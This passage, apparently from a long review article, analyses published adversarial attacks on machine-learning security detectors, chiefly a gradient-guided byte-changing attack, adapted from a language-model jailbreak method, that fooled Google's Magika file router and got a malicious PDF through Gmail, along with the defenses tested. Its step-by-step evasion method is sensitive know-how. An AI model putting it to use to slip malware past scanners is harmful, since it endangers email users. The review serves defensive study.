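where *x* is the list of bytes that Magika reads. The loss is 0.01 when Magika gives the true type a probability of 99%, and 3.0 when the probability is 5%.

There are about 8 × 10²⁵ ways to change five of the 1,536 bytes, so trying them all is impossible. As in Kaspersky's attack, the gradient narrows the search. Changing byte *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ′ raises the loss by roughly

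(slope of the loss at *i*) × (*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ).

For instance, if the slope is 0.02, raising a byte from 40 to 140 should add about 2 to the loss. This is only an estimate, because the slope changes along the way. The attack therefore uses the gradient to make a shortlist and the model itself to check it:

1. Calculate the slope at every byte the attacker can change.
2. Shortlist the bytes with the steepest slopes.
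3. Make many candidate files, each with one shortlisted byte changed in the helpful direction.
4. Run the candidates through the model and keep the one that best hides the true type.
5. Repeat until the model names a different type.

Nasr and colleagues adapted this method from an attack on language models called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for text to add to the end of a user's command. For files, they replaced existing bytes instead of adding new ones.

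The attack needs the model's weights, which Google had published. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the same version, and confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behavior with the public model's. Anyone could therefore have run a white-box attack on this part of Gmail without breaking into Google.

### Five bytes, if the file may break

The researchers first altered 1,130 files, ten of each type, ignoring whether they would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them, and changing fewer than three was enough for over half.

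Nasr and colleagues describe these as malware samples, but they took the files from Magika's test set. Fratantonio and colleagues built that set and left out any file from VirusTotal that an antivirus engine had flagged, so most of the files were probably harmless. This may matter little, since Magika only identifies a file's type. But malware authors often disguise their files, and an unusual file could be easier or harder to alter so that Magika misclassifies it.

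The 90% success rate appears to count any wrong file type, including some that wouldn't help an attacker much. If Magika mistakes an Excel workbook for a Word document, for example, the file may still reach a scanner for Office malware. The share of files sent to a scanner that can't analyze them could therefore be lower.

The study also lacks a baseline of random changes like the one in Endgame's tests. Nasr and colleagues discuss an attacker who picks candidates at random and keeps the best, but they don't report a comparable success rate for that attacker against the unprotected model, so readers can't tell how much the gradient contributed to the attack's success.

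### Thirteen bytes, if the file must stay valid

An altered file is useful to an attacker only if the victim's computer recognizes its type and the right program can read it. Many formats start with a fixed marker that must stay in place. Others contain lengths, pointers or checksums that must match the rest of the file.

Most formats also have blind spots, which are bytes that a program ignores or treats as unimportant, such as comments in a PDF or a script. Some archives still work when unrelated data comes before them. The researchers found room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes within the first 2,048 bytes of most common binary formats.

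They then limited the attack to blind spots in seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time with up to 13 changed bytes, and always when there was no limit. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

If the team used only the ten files per format in its main collection, these results rest on 70 files, and 90% for one format means nine files out of ten. That is enough to show a serious weakness but not to rank the formats precisely. The researchers ran only the malware files in their Gmail demonstration to check that they still worked. For the others, the evidence that they still worked is that the changes stayed within parts of the format that shouldn't affect how the file works.

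Thirteen bytes is almost 1% of what Magika reads. The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since changing 1,000 unused bytes may be no harder than changing ten. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare one defense with another.

### One malicious PDF sent through Gmail

The researchers next tested the whole system with a malicious PDF from VirusTotal. They chose one that popular antivirus scanners had missed, so that it wouldn't match a known signature.

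Gmail's other checks complicated the test. Gmail immediately rejects an attachment named "sample.exe", and it appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would have classified it. The researchers therefore removed the file's extension. They also altered the file to mislead older type-checking tools, then changed bytes in its blind spots until Magika no longer identified it as a PDF. Gmail delivered the message to a second account that the researchers controlled.

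Removing the file extension made the attack less practical because many computers use the extension to choose which program opens a file. The PDF still opened in the normal viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, an attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

This demonstration proves that a malicious file could get past every check Gmail applied to that message, but not that misrouting was the cause. The researchers had chosen a PDF that other scanners missed, and Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. They report no result for the unmodified PDF.

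The evidence would have been much stronger with two more messages, one carrying the original PDF with only its extension removed and the other a copy altered to mislead the older tools but not Magika. If Gmail had blocked both but delivered the file that misled Magika, Magika's error would have been the likely reason.

A single delivery also isn't enough to estimate how often the attack would succeed against Gmail. The 90% applies to Magika alone, and an attack on Gmail has to get past other checks too. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a set of Google slides, mentions sandboxes that supplement Gmail's scanners when needed. A sandbox could catch a PDF that does something harmful when opened, but Nasr and colleagues don't say whether one examined theirs.

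### A private model with different random choices

The simplest fix is to stop using the published weights. Google could retrain Magika with different random starting values, keep the new model private and leave the old one public.

To test this and other repairs, Nasr and colleagues assumed that an attacker would know Magika's design and how Google trained it, but not the private model's weights. The attacker could collect similar files and train surrogate models. To simulate this attacker, they gathered about 20 million files. They call the attack black-box, although it is closer to gray-box because the attacker knows so much about the model.

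Samples made against one surrogate fooled the private model 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. The attack on the public weights had reached 90% with only five. Retraining therefore helps against an attacker with one surrogate, but an attacker can train more and look for changes that fool all of them. With *N* surrogates, the search works on their average loss:

*L* = (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ) / *N*.

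A change that exploits something all the models have learned affects this average much more than one that exploits a quirk of a single model, and it probably works on the private model too. Adding even a second surrogate made the attack clearly more effective. As the researchers added more, it became almost as effective as an attack on the private model itself.

Training a surrogate for such a small model takes little compute. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. They made 30 passes through the data, at about five and a half hours each, and the model was already very accurate after the first few.

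This agrees with Kaspersky's test, in which hiding the weights of a malware network did little to protect it.

### A different design, or different bytes

A private model can also have a different architecture from the public one. Attacks that used a single surrogate succeeded less often in this case than when the two architectures matched. Nasr and colleagues then trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, each of which had to identify at least 95% of test files correctly. Success rose again as they added more surrogates, though they note that even this couldn't guarantee evasion.

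Next, they changed which bytes the private model reads. It still took 1,536 bytes in three slices, but the slices' starting points and lengths were secret, so an attacker might alter bytes the model never reads. This made attacks using one surrogate model much harder.

The researchers trained surrogate models with randomly chosen slices, which they shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. With enough surrogates, in collections of up to 4,096, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker doesn't have to guess exactly which slices the model reads, because a 512-byte slice that is off by 20 bytes still contains 492 of the right bytes.

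An attacker can also narrow down the guesses by sending specially made files and watching how the system classifies them. In the researchers' test, this reduced the number of surrogates needed, but the attack still took more effort than one on a model whose slices were public.

### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Unlike these repairs, adversarial training makes Magika noticeably worse at identifying the types of ordinary files. The researchers generated altered files for training the private model by attacking the public one, changing at most 5, 10 or 15 bytes per file.

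| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Wrong answers per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 10 |
| Up to 10 | 97% | 30 |
| Up to 15 | Below 90% | More than 100 |

A drop of two percentage points triples the number of mistakes. Magika handles hundreds of billions of files a week, and the drop would mean two billion more wrong answers for every 100 billion files. This estimate is rough because the test set has equal numbers of each file type and Gmail's traffic doesn't. Each extra mistake could send a malicious file to the wrong scanner, even if the attacker did nothing to cause it.

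Adversarial training also protected the models only against changes up to about the size they had seen in training. Larger changes succeeded almost every time, and an attacker who can change 1,000 bytes can easily exceed a limit of 15. Attackers could also train their surrogate models in the same way. Nasr and colleagues decided not to pursue adversarial training further.

Other forms of adversarial training might still work. The altered files came from attacks on the fixed public model, so the private model's training included no attacks on its own weaknesses, which changed as it trained. Generating new attacks on the private model throughout training might have protected it better, but could also have reduced its accuracy more.

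### Making the public model a poor guide

The researchers then tried changing the public model instead of the private one. Attacks transfer when the gradients of two models point in similar directions, because the same changes then raise the loss of both. A method called similarity unpairing trains the public model to remain accurate while its gradients point elsewhere. It minimizes

classification error + *λ* × cos(*g*, *g*′),

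where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the private and public models for the same file. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The weight *λ* sets how much the difference between the gradients matters compared with accuracy.

Ten extra passes of training made the public model less useful for attacking the private one, with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who knows the method can use it to train more surrogate models. In the researchers' test, doing so sharply reduced the number of bytes the attack needed to succeed 90% of the time.

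A new public version of Magika wouldn't have removed the copies people had been downloading since February 2024. If Gmail had kept running the original weights, attackers could still have used an old copy, so Google would have needed to replace Gmail's model too.

### One round of encryption

Gmail adopted a fix that scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It uses part of AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key. The software splits Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round of AES to each. The private model is trained to recognize file types from the scrambled bytes.

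The private model computes *f*(*E*(*x*, *K*)) instead of *f*(*x*), where *E* is the scrambling step and *K* is its secret key. An attacker who doesn't know *K* can train surrogates with other keys, but those surrogates learn from differently scrambled bytes. A change that misleads a surrogate will usually alter the input to Gmail's model in an unrelated way.

The secret slices used the same idea but had too few useful settings. A random guess at a slice often overlaps the right one. A random guess at a 16-byte key, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, will almost certainly be wrong in nearly every byte. Google uses the key to deliberately create the kind of mismatch that may have defeated Kaspersky's surrogate in the 2021 contest.

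A model can learn from encrypted files because identical blocks always give identical results under the same key, so the opening bytes of a PDF turn into a pattern it can recognize. When the researchers tried a mode of AES in which each block affects the next, the model's accuracy fell sharply.

Using only one round matters for the same reason. In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block changes four of the 16 output bytes, and after two rounds it changes all 16. PDF files, for example, can have different version numbers near the start. Most of the output bytes for that block still match after one round, but none do after two. This probably explains why one round had little effect on accuracy, while adding more reduced it substantially.

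Magika already takes several milliseconds per file, and one round adds less than a microsecond. Three rounds would still add well under a millisecond, so the reason to stop at one is accuracy.

### What the repair achieved

The researchers attacked the protected model with 512 surrogates, each with its own key, random starting values and sample of the training data. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. If each surrogate took as long to train as the original Magika, one desktop computer would need more than nine years to train them all, but an attacker with 512 of them would need a week.

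Some of the remaining successes may not depend on the surrogates. Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes at random could also fool the protected model. Such changes damage the evidence any model needs to identify the file type, rather than exploiting the public version of Magika.

This limits what the 20% means in practice. Fifty bytes is about 3% of what Magika reads, but in many formats an attacker can change over 1,000 bytes near the beginning alone. The repair makes the public model much less useful to an attacker, but the researchers don't claim that Magika can now withstand every large change.

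Nasr and colleagues also don't explain how their attack handled the AES step. AES replaces bytes by looking them up in a table, which isn't differentiable, so an attacker has to approximate the gradient or search without one. If the attack relied on poor gradients, the 20% may partly reflect a weak attack, and a method designed for the encryption step could do better.

An attacker who obtained both the key and the weights could mount a white-box attack again. Gmail can keep the key on its servers, but replacing a leaked key would require training a new model, because the old model works only on bytes scrambled with the old key.

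Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who can learn from the live system's outputs. Nasr and colleagues say attacking the protected model directly works better than relying on surrogates. Such an attack needs many attempts, though. In their tests of the search method, results kept improving until the attack tried about 8,000 candidates at each step. Gmail should easily detect that many nearly identical attachments, and a sender would normally learn only whether the message got through, not which file type Magika assigned.

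A cleverer attacker might use queries to learn about the key. The researchers tried this against the secret slices, where test files helped reveal the starting points, but they describe no similar test against the encryption. Such a test would be worth doing because a single round of AES is easy to break if someone can see its output, which is why full AES uses at least ten. Gmail doesn't reveal the scrambled bytes, but its decisions depend on them and could leak some information.

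The researchers say none of the attacks they describe still works against Gmail. They cite the laboratory results as evidence but don't report sending the altered PDF again. A repeat of that test would also need the controls that the first one lacked, since Gmail's PDF scanner might recognize the file by then.

### Should Google have published the model?

Google released Magika so that other developers could identify files more accurately and researchers would have a reliable tool. Its creators, Fratantonio and colleagues, wrote that attackers could use the open model to find small changes to files that would fool it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. They said they were "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community". Gmail used the model anyway because it was more accurate than the older tools on many important file types.

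Publishing Magika made the attack much easier, because an attacker could test attempts privately on an exact copy of the model Gmail uses to route files. Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing the model also lets researchers study a real system and develop better defenses. Their own study is weak evidence for that benefit. They worked at Google and several had built the model, so they could presumably have done the same work if Magika had been closed.

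The stronger argument for making Magika open is that security companies can test it before relying on it, and independent researchers can look for weaknesses that Google has missed. Keeping it closed wouldn't have removed the underlying weakness. The older tools had public rules that people had already learned to evade.

Gmail was in danger mainly because it ran the same weights that Google had published. Separating the two models lets Google keep sharing Magika without giving attackers a copy of Gmail's version. But outsiders can no longer check the model that protects Gmail's users, and a weakness they find in the public version may not exist in the private one.

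The separation also doesn't protect other users of the public model. VirusTotal uses Magika to analyze submitted files, and Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month. A key included in a public download wouldn't be secret, so each organization would have to train its own model with its own key and keep both on its servers. Nasr and colleagues promised to release the code for their defense, but Google's training data is proprietary, so others would also have to collect millions of files.

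For many of these users, a simpler precaution may be enough, which is not to let Magika's answer exempt a file from scanning. If Magika's answer differs from the file's extension or from another type-checking tool's result, the system can send the file to the scanners for every type named. Nasr and colleagues didn't test this. It would take extra scanning time, and it wouldn't have helped with their PDF, which had no extension and which the older tools had also misidentified.

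No one appears to have independently tested the encryption defense since the study. Google's announcement of Magika 1.0, a month later, covers new file types and faster software but not the attack or the defense. As of July 2026, Magika's documentation doesn't cover them either. It still describes Magika as routing files for Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous websites and downloads. Nasr and colleagues report deploying the defense only in Gmail, so it is unclear whether the other two services have it.

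## What the cases share, where they differ and how strong the evidence is

The table lists the published attacks on security detectors and the repairs that followed. It omits Microsoft's exercises on Azure and on an image model because their targets weren't detectors.

| Case | Target | Attacker's access | Tester | Evasion rate | Repair | Deployment stated? | Repaired model attacked again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
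| Endgame, domain names (2016) | Stand-in | None to the target | Staff | None given; target missed 52% of generated names | Retraining | No | No |
| Endgame, gym-malware (2018) | Stand-in | Verdicts and features | Staff and academics | 10–24% | Retraining | No | Only by the old agent |
| Microsoft Defender (2018–19) | Ensemble, through its inputs | Control of some inputs | Staff | None given | Ensembles, monotonic models | Yes | Not with altered malware |
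| Trend Micro (2018) | Unnamed detector | Scores, or verdicts only | Staff | None given; 1 usable file in 60 or 500 | Hidden scores, retraining, other layers (all as advice) | No | No |
| CrowdStrike, twin files (2019) | Stand-in | Verdicts | Staff | None given | Training on twins | No | Yes, with random text again |
| CrowdStrike, pipeline (2023) | Experimental model | Not stated | Staff | None given | Retraining | Yes | Not reported |
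| Malware contests (2019–21) | Public and contestants' models | Full models, later mostly verdicts | Outsiders, by invitation | Maximum score in 2019 and 2020, 196 of 300 points in 2021 | None by a vendor | No | Not applicable |
| CUJO AI, phishing (2021) | Models built for a contest | Scores | Outsiders, by invitation | 100% for four of nine teams | Models that read page structure | No | Yes, in 2022; no rate given |
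| Kaspersky (2021) | Stand-in | White-box and gray-box | Staff | 89% | Several tried, none adequate | No | Yes; two repairs failed |
| Palo Alto Networks, traffic (2020) | Stand-in | Scores | Staff | None given | Retraining of a related model | No | No |
| Palo Alto Networks, domain names (2020) | Public model | Not stated | Staff | Over 64% in 16 chosen families | None | No | No |
| Palo Alto Networks, JavaScript (2024) | Own detector, version unclear | Scores | Staff | 88% | Retraining | Yes | Not reported |
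| Google, Magika (2025) | Copy of the live router; one message through Gmail | White-box | Staff | 90% | Private model with a secret key | Yes, in Gmail | Yes, through surrogates: 20% |

Most of these attacks targeted something other than the running product. Four rows list a deployed repair, but only Google also reports attacking the repaired model with altered files.

### Why the evasion rates can't be ranked

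The researchers counted different things, so the table can't be used to rank the models, even though Endgame's appears to be the strongest and Google's router one of the weakest. Endgame counted original malware files, and a file evaded the model if any version got through within ten changes. Trend Micro counted generated files, of which one in 60 was usable. If every generated file has an independent 1-in-60 chance, an attacker who makes 300 versions of one piece of malware has a chance of 1 − (59/60)³⁰⁰, or over 99%, of getting at least one that works. Trend Micro could have reported that search as a success rate of 1.7% per generated file or over 99% per original file.

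Thresholds differ too. Kaspersky allowed its network one false alarm in 100,000 files, while Palo Alto Networks gave no threshold for its JavaScript detector. Magika doesn't separate harmless files from malicious ones, and its 90% figure counts any wrong file type.

The permitted changes may matter as much as the model. Endgame's agent chose only the kind of change and the details were random, while Kaspersky's attack picked the exact string bits that lowered the score most. When a later tool made random changes that could include content from harmless programs, 89.2% of files evaded the EMBER model, even though the attack involved no learning.

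An evasion rate also has to be multiplied by the share of evasive files that still work. For Endgame's best result, this gives 24% × 0.8 = 19%. The 0.8 comes from only ten files, eight of which worked. A standard 95% confidence interval for that share is about 44% to 97%, so the rate of files that both evade detection and work could be anywhere from 11% to 23%. Kaspersky's 89% can't be corrected this way because the team tested feature lists and built no files.

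Finally, nearly all the rates describe one model on its own. Google's single message through Gmail gives no rate.

### What each kind of repair leaves open

Endgame, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks retrained their models on adversarial samples. Retraining helps mainly against changes like those in the training data. Google found that larger changes beat its retrained router almost every time.

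The attack that supplies the samples also has to be strong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and found that a model trained on a weak attack doesn't resist stronger ones. Many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A vendor that adds a second defense to a retrained model should therefore also test the retrained model without it.

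Microsoft changed the model itself. Its monotonic models are the only repair in the table with a mathematical guarantee, which is only that adding content to a file cannot make the model score it as less malicious. An attacker can still pack the file or rewrite the malicious part, as Palo Alto Networks' language model did. CUJO AI instead changed the input to its models, which stopped the previous year's attacks but not new ones.

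Trend Micro advised vendors to hide scores, and Google hid a key. Attackers can respond with surrogate models or many queries, and their success depends on what the vendor hides. Kaspersky's surrogates used the same features as the target, and samples made on them worked about as well as white-box samples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an earlier study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. So a vendor gains more by hiding how it prepares the input than by hiding the weights alone, at least until someone steals the secret.

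Kaspersky, Trend Micro and Microsoft also count on other parts of the product to catch what one model misses. This works well only if the parts miss different files. Suppose a static model and a behavior monitor each miss 20% of altered malware. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% gets past both, but if they miss the same files, 20% gets through. None of the vendors' tests measured how much of the altered malware the full product would miss. In Gmail, the layers depended on each other, because a mistake by the router could keep a file from reaching the right scanner.

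### Testing a repair against someone who knows about it

A vendor that repairs a model and reruns the old attack learns only whether that attack still works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a harder test, the adaptive attack, which the tester builds after the defense is complete, knowing how it works. If the vendor then changes the defense, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

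Even adaptive attacks are easy to do badly as a test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no one evaluated defenses with them in 2017, about a third of researchers did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team still got past all thirteen defenses it examined, though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The team's attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Some defenses had many parts but failed as soon as one or two parts failed.

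Those thirteen defenses were meant to withstand small changes by an attacker with full knowledge. Malware authors can make much larger changes but usually know less, so the result doesn't apply directly to malware detectors. It still suggests that vendors' repairs need more scrutiny than they have had.

Kaspersky's dropout test, which flags a file if its scores vary too much between runs, shows what an adaptive attack might look like. An attacker who knew about the test could use a standard method for randomized models, which averages the gradient over many random versions of the network:

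(1/*n*) × (∇*f*₁(*x*) + … + ∇*f*ₙ(*x*)),

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the scores from *n* versions. Following this average favors changes that lower the score in most versions, so the altered file's scores would probably vary less.

Google came closest to an adaptive test, since its simulated attacker knew about the encryption and trained surrogates with other keys. That attack might be stronger if it ran the real encryption step to compute the score but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, a known method for steps that have no usable gradient. However, a good approximation of an AES round may be hard to find.

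The success rate also depends on how the tester combines several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the best attack on each input. If one attack works on 40 files out of 100 and another works on 40 different ones, the combined success rate is 80%. Košťál and Jureček's 98% against the old EMBER model came from a similar count.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to be designed for its target. If they are right, Counterfit or CrowdStrike's pipeline can repeat known attacks but can't replace a person who studies how a detector was repaired. The conclusion dates from 2020 and may be too strong now that AI agents can write and test code.

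Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that language-model research may repeat the same mistake. They argue that a decade of improvised defenses seemed effective until later tests exposed most of them as flawed. Vendors can test more rigorously. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how defenses for Google's language model were tested with attacks adapted to them.

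### What vendors publish and what they hold back

Vendors choose which tests to publish. Successful attacks make better conference talks and successful repairs make better blog posts, so the published figures may well exaggerate how well both work. Kaspersky and Google deserve more trust on this point because they also described repairs that didn't work.

Vendors can also claim more than their tests show. Nasr and colleagues write in their ethics statement that none of their attacks still works against Gmail, but in the main text they say only that the attacks are "unlikely to remain effective".

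An undated article by ReversingLabs, which sells software for static file analysis, makes a broader claim than its test supports. The company retrained its PE malware model on feature lists that it had randomly altered by adding signs of harmless software and changing features of the file headers. It didn't build altered files, and saw this as an advantage because a defender can prepare for theoretical attacks without making working samples. The company then made up to ten random changes of the same kinds to each of millions of test samples. The retrained model changed its verdict far less often than the old one, with no reported loss of performance on unaltered samples. ReversingLabs said it would harden all its future PE models this way and that users would be "more protected from existing and future adversarial attacks". The test supports this only for random changes to the features the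 company selected. Kaspersky also trained a network on random additions, and found that this didn't protect it against deliberately chosen ones.

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some details. Kaspersky warns that an attacker can use knowledge of a model's features and training data. Nasr and colleagues kept their attack code private so that criminals couldn't use it in malware campaigns, though they invited universities to ask for it. But vendors often also leave out the false positive rate or the number of test files, which would help an attacker very little.

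Outsiders could check more sensitive details under supervision. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point to "transparency centers", secure sites where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors examine source code, and suggest that future centers could also cover machine-learning systems. A visitor might then attack a repaired detector and publish the evasion rate without revealing the method.

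### What companies said in 2020

That proposal came out of interviews that Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft held with 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Their best-known result is that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, a figure Microsoft repeated when it released Counterfit. The study's introduction gives this figure, but its findings give 22 of 25, because three government organizations didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The two shares are nearly the same, at 89% and 88%.

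Few of the organizations were preparing for attacks on their models. Five said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations could pick only one.) One security analyst said that targeted phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

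The sample left out startups, and most of the organizations were based in the United States or Europe. Microsoft later released a tool of the kind these organizations lacked, so it had some interest in the result.

The interviews are now old, and newer work has followed their design. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes interviews with industry professionals designed to test, among other things, whether a person's background affects their concern and whether time and money affect the adoption of protections. It also cites a 2021 study of 72 practitioners, which found low awareness of security and privacy threats because companies put functionality first. Neither of the older studies shows how well detector vendors prepare today.

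### Do real attackers work this way?

Some researchers share the analyst's doubts. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given defenses against adversarial machine learning a low priority. Hyrum Anderson led Endgame's gym-malware work, and co-author Fabio Pierazzi helped define problem-space attacks.

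Apruzzese and colleagues presented their evidence at a conference in February 2023. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages, dating from July 2022, for which a security company's detector gave uncertain results. The vast majority simply differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

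This evidence could easily miss the attacks in question. A detector would score a well-optimized page as clearly harmless, so the page wouldn't appear among the uncertain cases. Palo Alto Networks' rewritten script, for instance, went from a score of almost 1 to 0.008. An incident database also can't include attacks that no one noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in their slides they answer whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detectors of network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search.

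Their argument about the resources an attack takes is stronger. Attackers have to beat a whole system, and they will choose the way that takes the fewest resources. At Facebook, the first layers of the spam filter are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker gets poor feedback.

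Researchers usually measure what an attack requires by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In the 2021 phishing contest, the first-placed team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed contestant used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from top security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

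The objection to gradients applies to only some of the vendors' tests. Kaspersky and Google used gradients to choose their changes, and Endgame used them to train DeepDGA. Trend Micro recombined changes by trial and error, Palo Alto Networks had a language model try one rewrite after another, and Endgame's random changes did almost as well as its trained agent. These methods are closer to the guesswork that practitioners describe, although several of the tests gave the attacker scores that a real attacker might not see.

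Raff and colleagues turn the cost argument into a formula. Let *A* be an ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. In the simplest version, every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else, and all errors cost the same. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when

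*z* = *pA*.

As a rough example, Google's adversarial training lowered the router's accuracy from 99% to 97%, so *A* is 0.99 and *z* is 0.02. The retrained router would make fewer mistakes overall only if attacks made up more than 2% of all files. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share would fall to roughly 1 in 5,000. Both figures are too favorable to the retrained router, since it resisted only small changes.

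Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models now. They note that packing malware is an easier way to get past antivirus products than using machine learning to attack them. But they consider black-box and gray-box evasion realistic. They also make an exception for models that run on customers' machines, where attackers can take the software apart, and cite the attack on Cylance's antivirus product as an example. Raff works at CrowdStrike, though he began this research at another company.

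Nasr and colleagues accept that an adversarial attack is rarely an attacker's easiest option, but argue that it was a sensible choice against Gmail because disguising malware from a sophisticated scanner is laborious, while misleading the router took changes to a few bytes and a model that anyone could download. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much work disguising the malware would have taken. For a fair comparison, they could have given a malware specialist the same PDF and the same number of hours to get it through Gmail by ordinary means.
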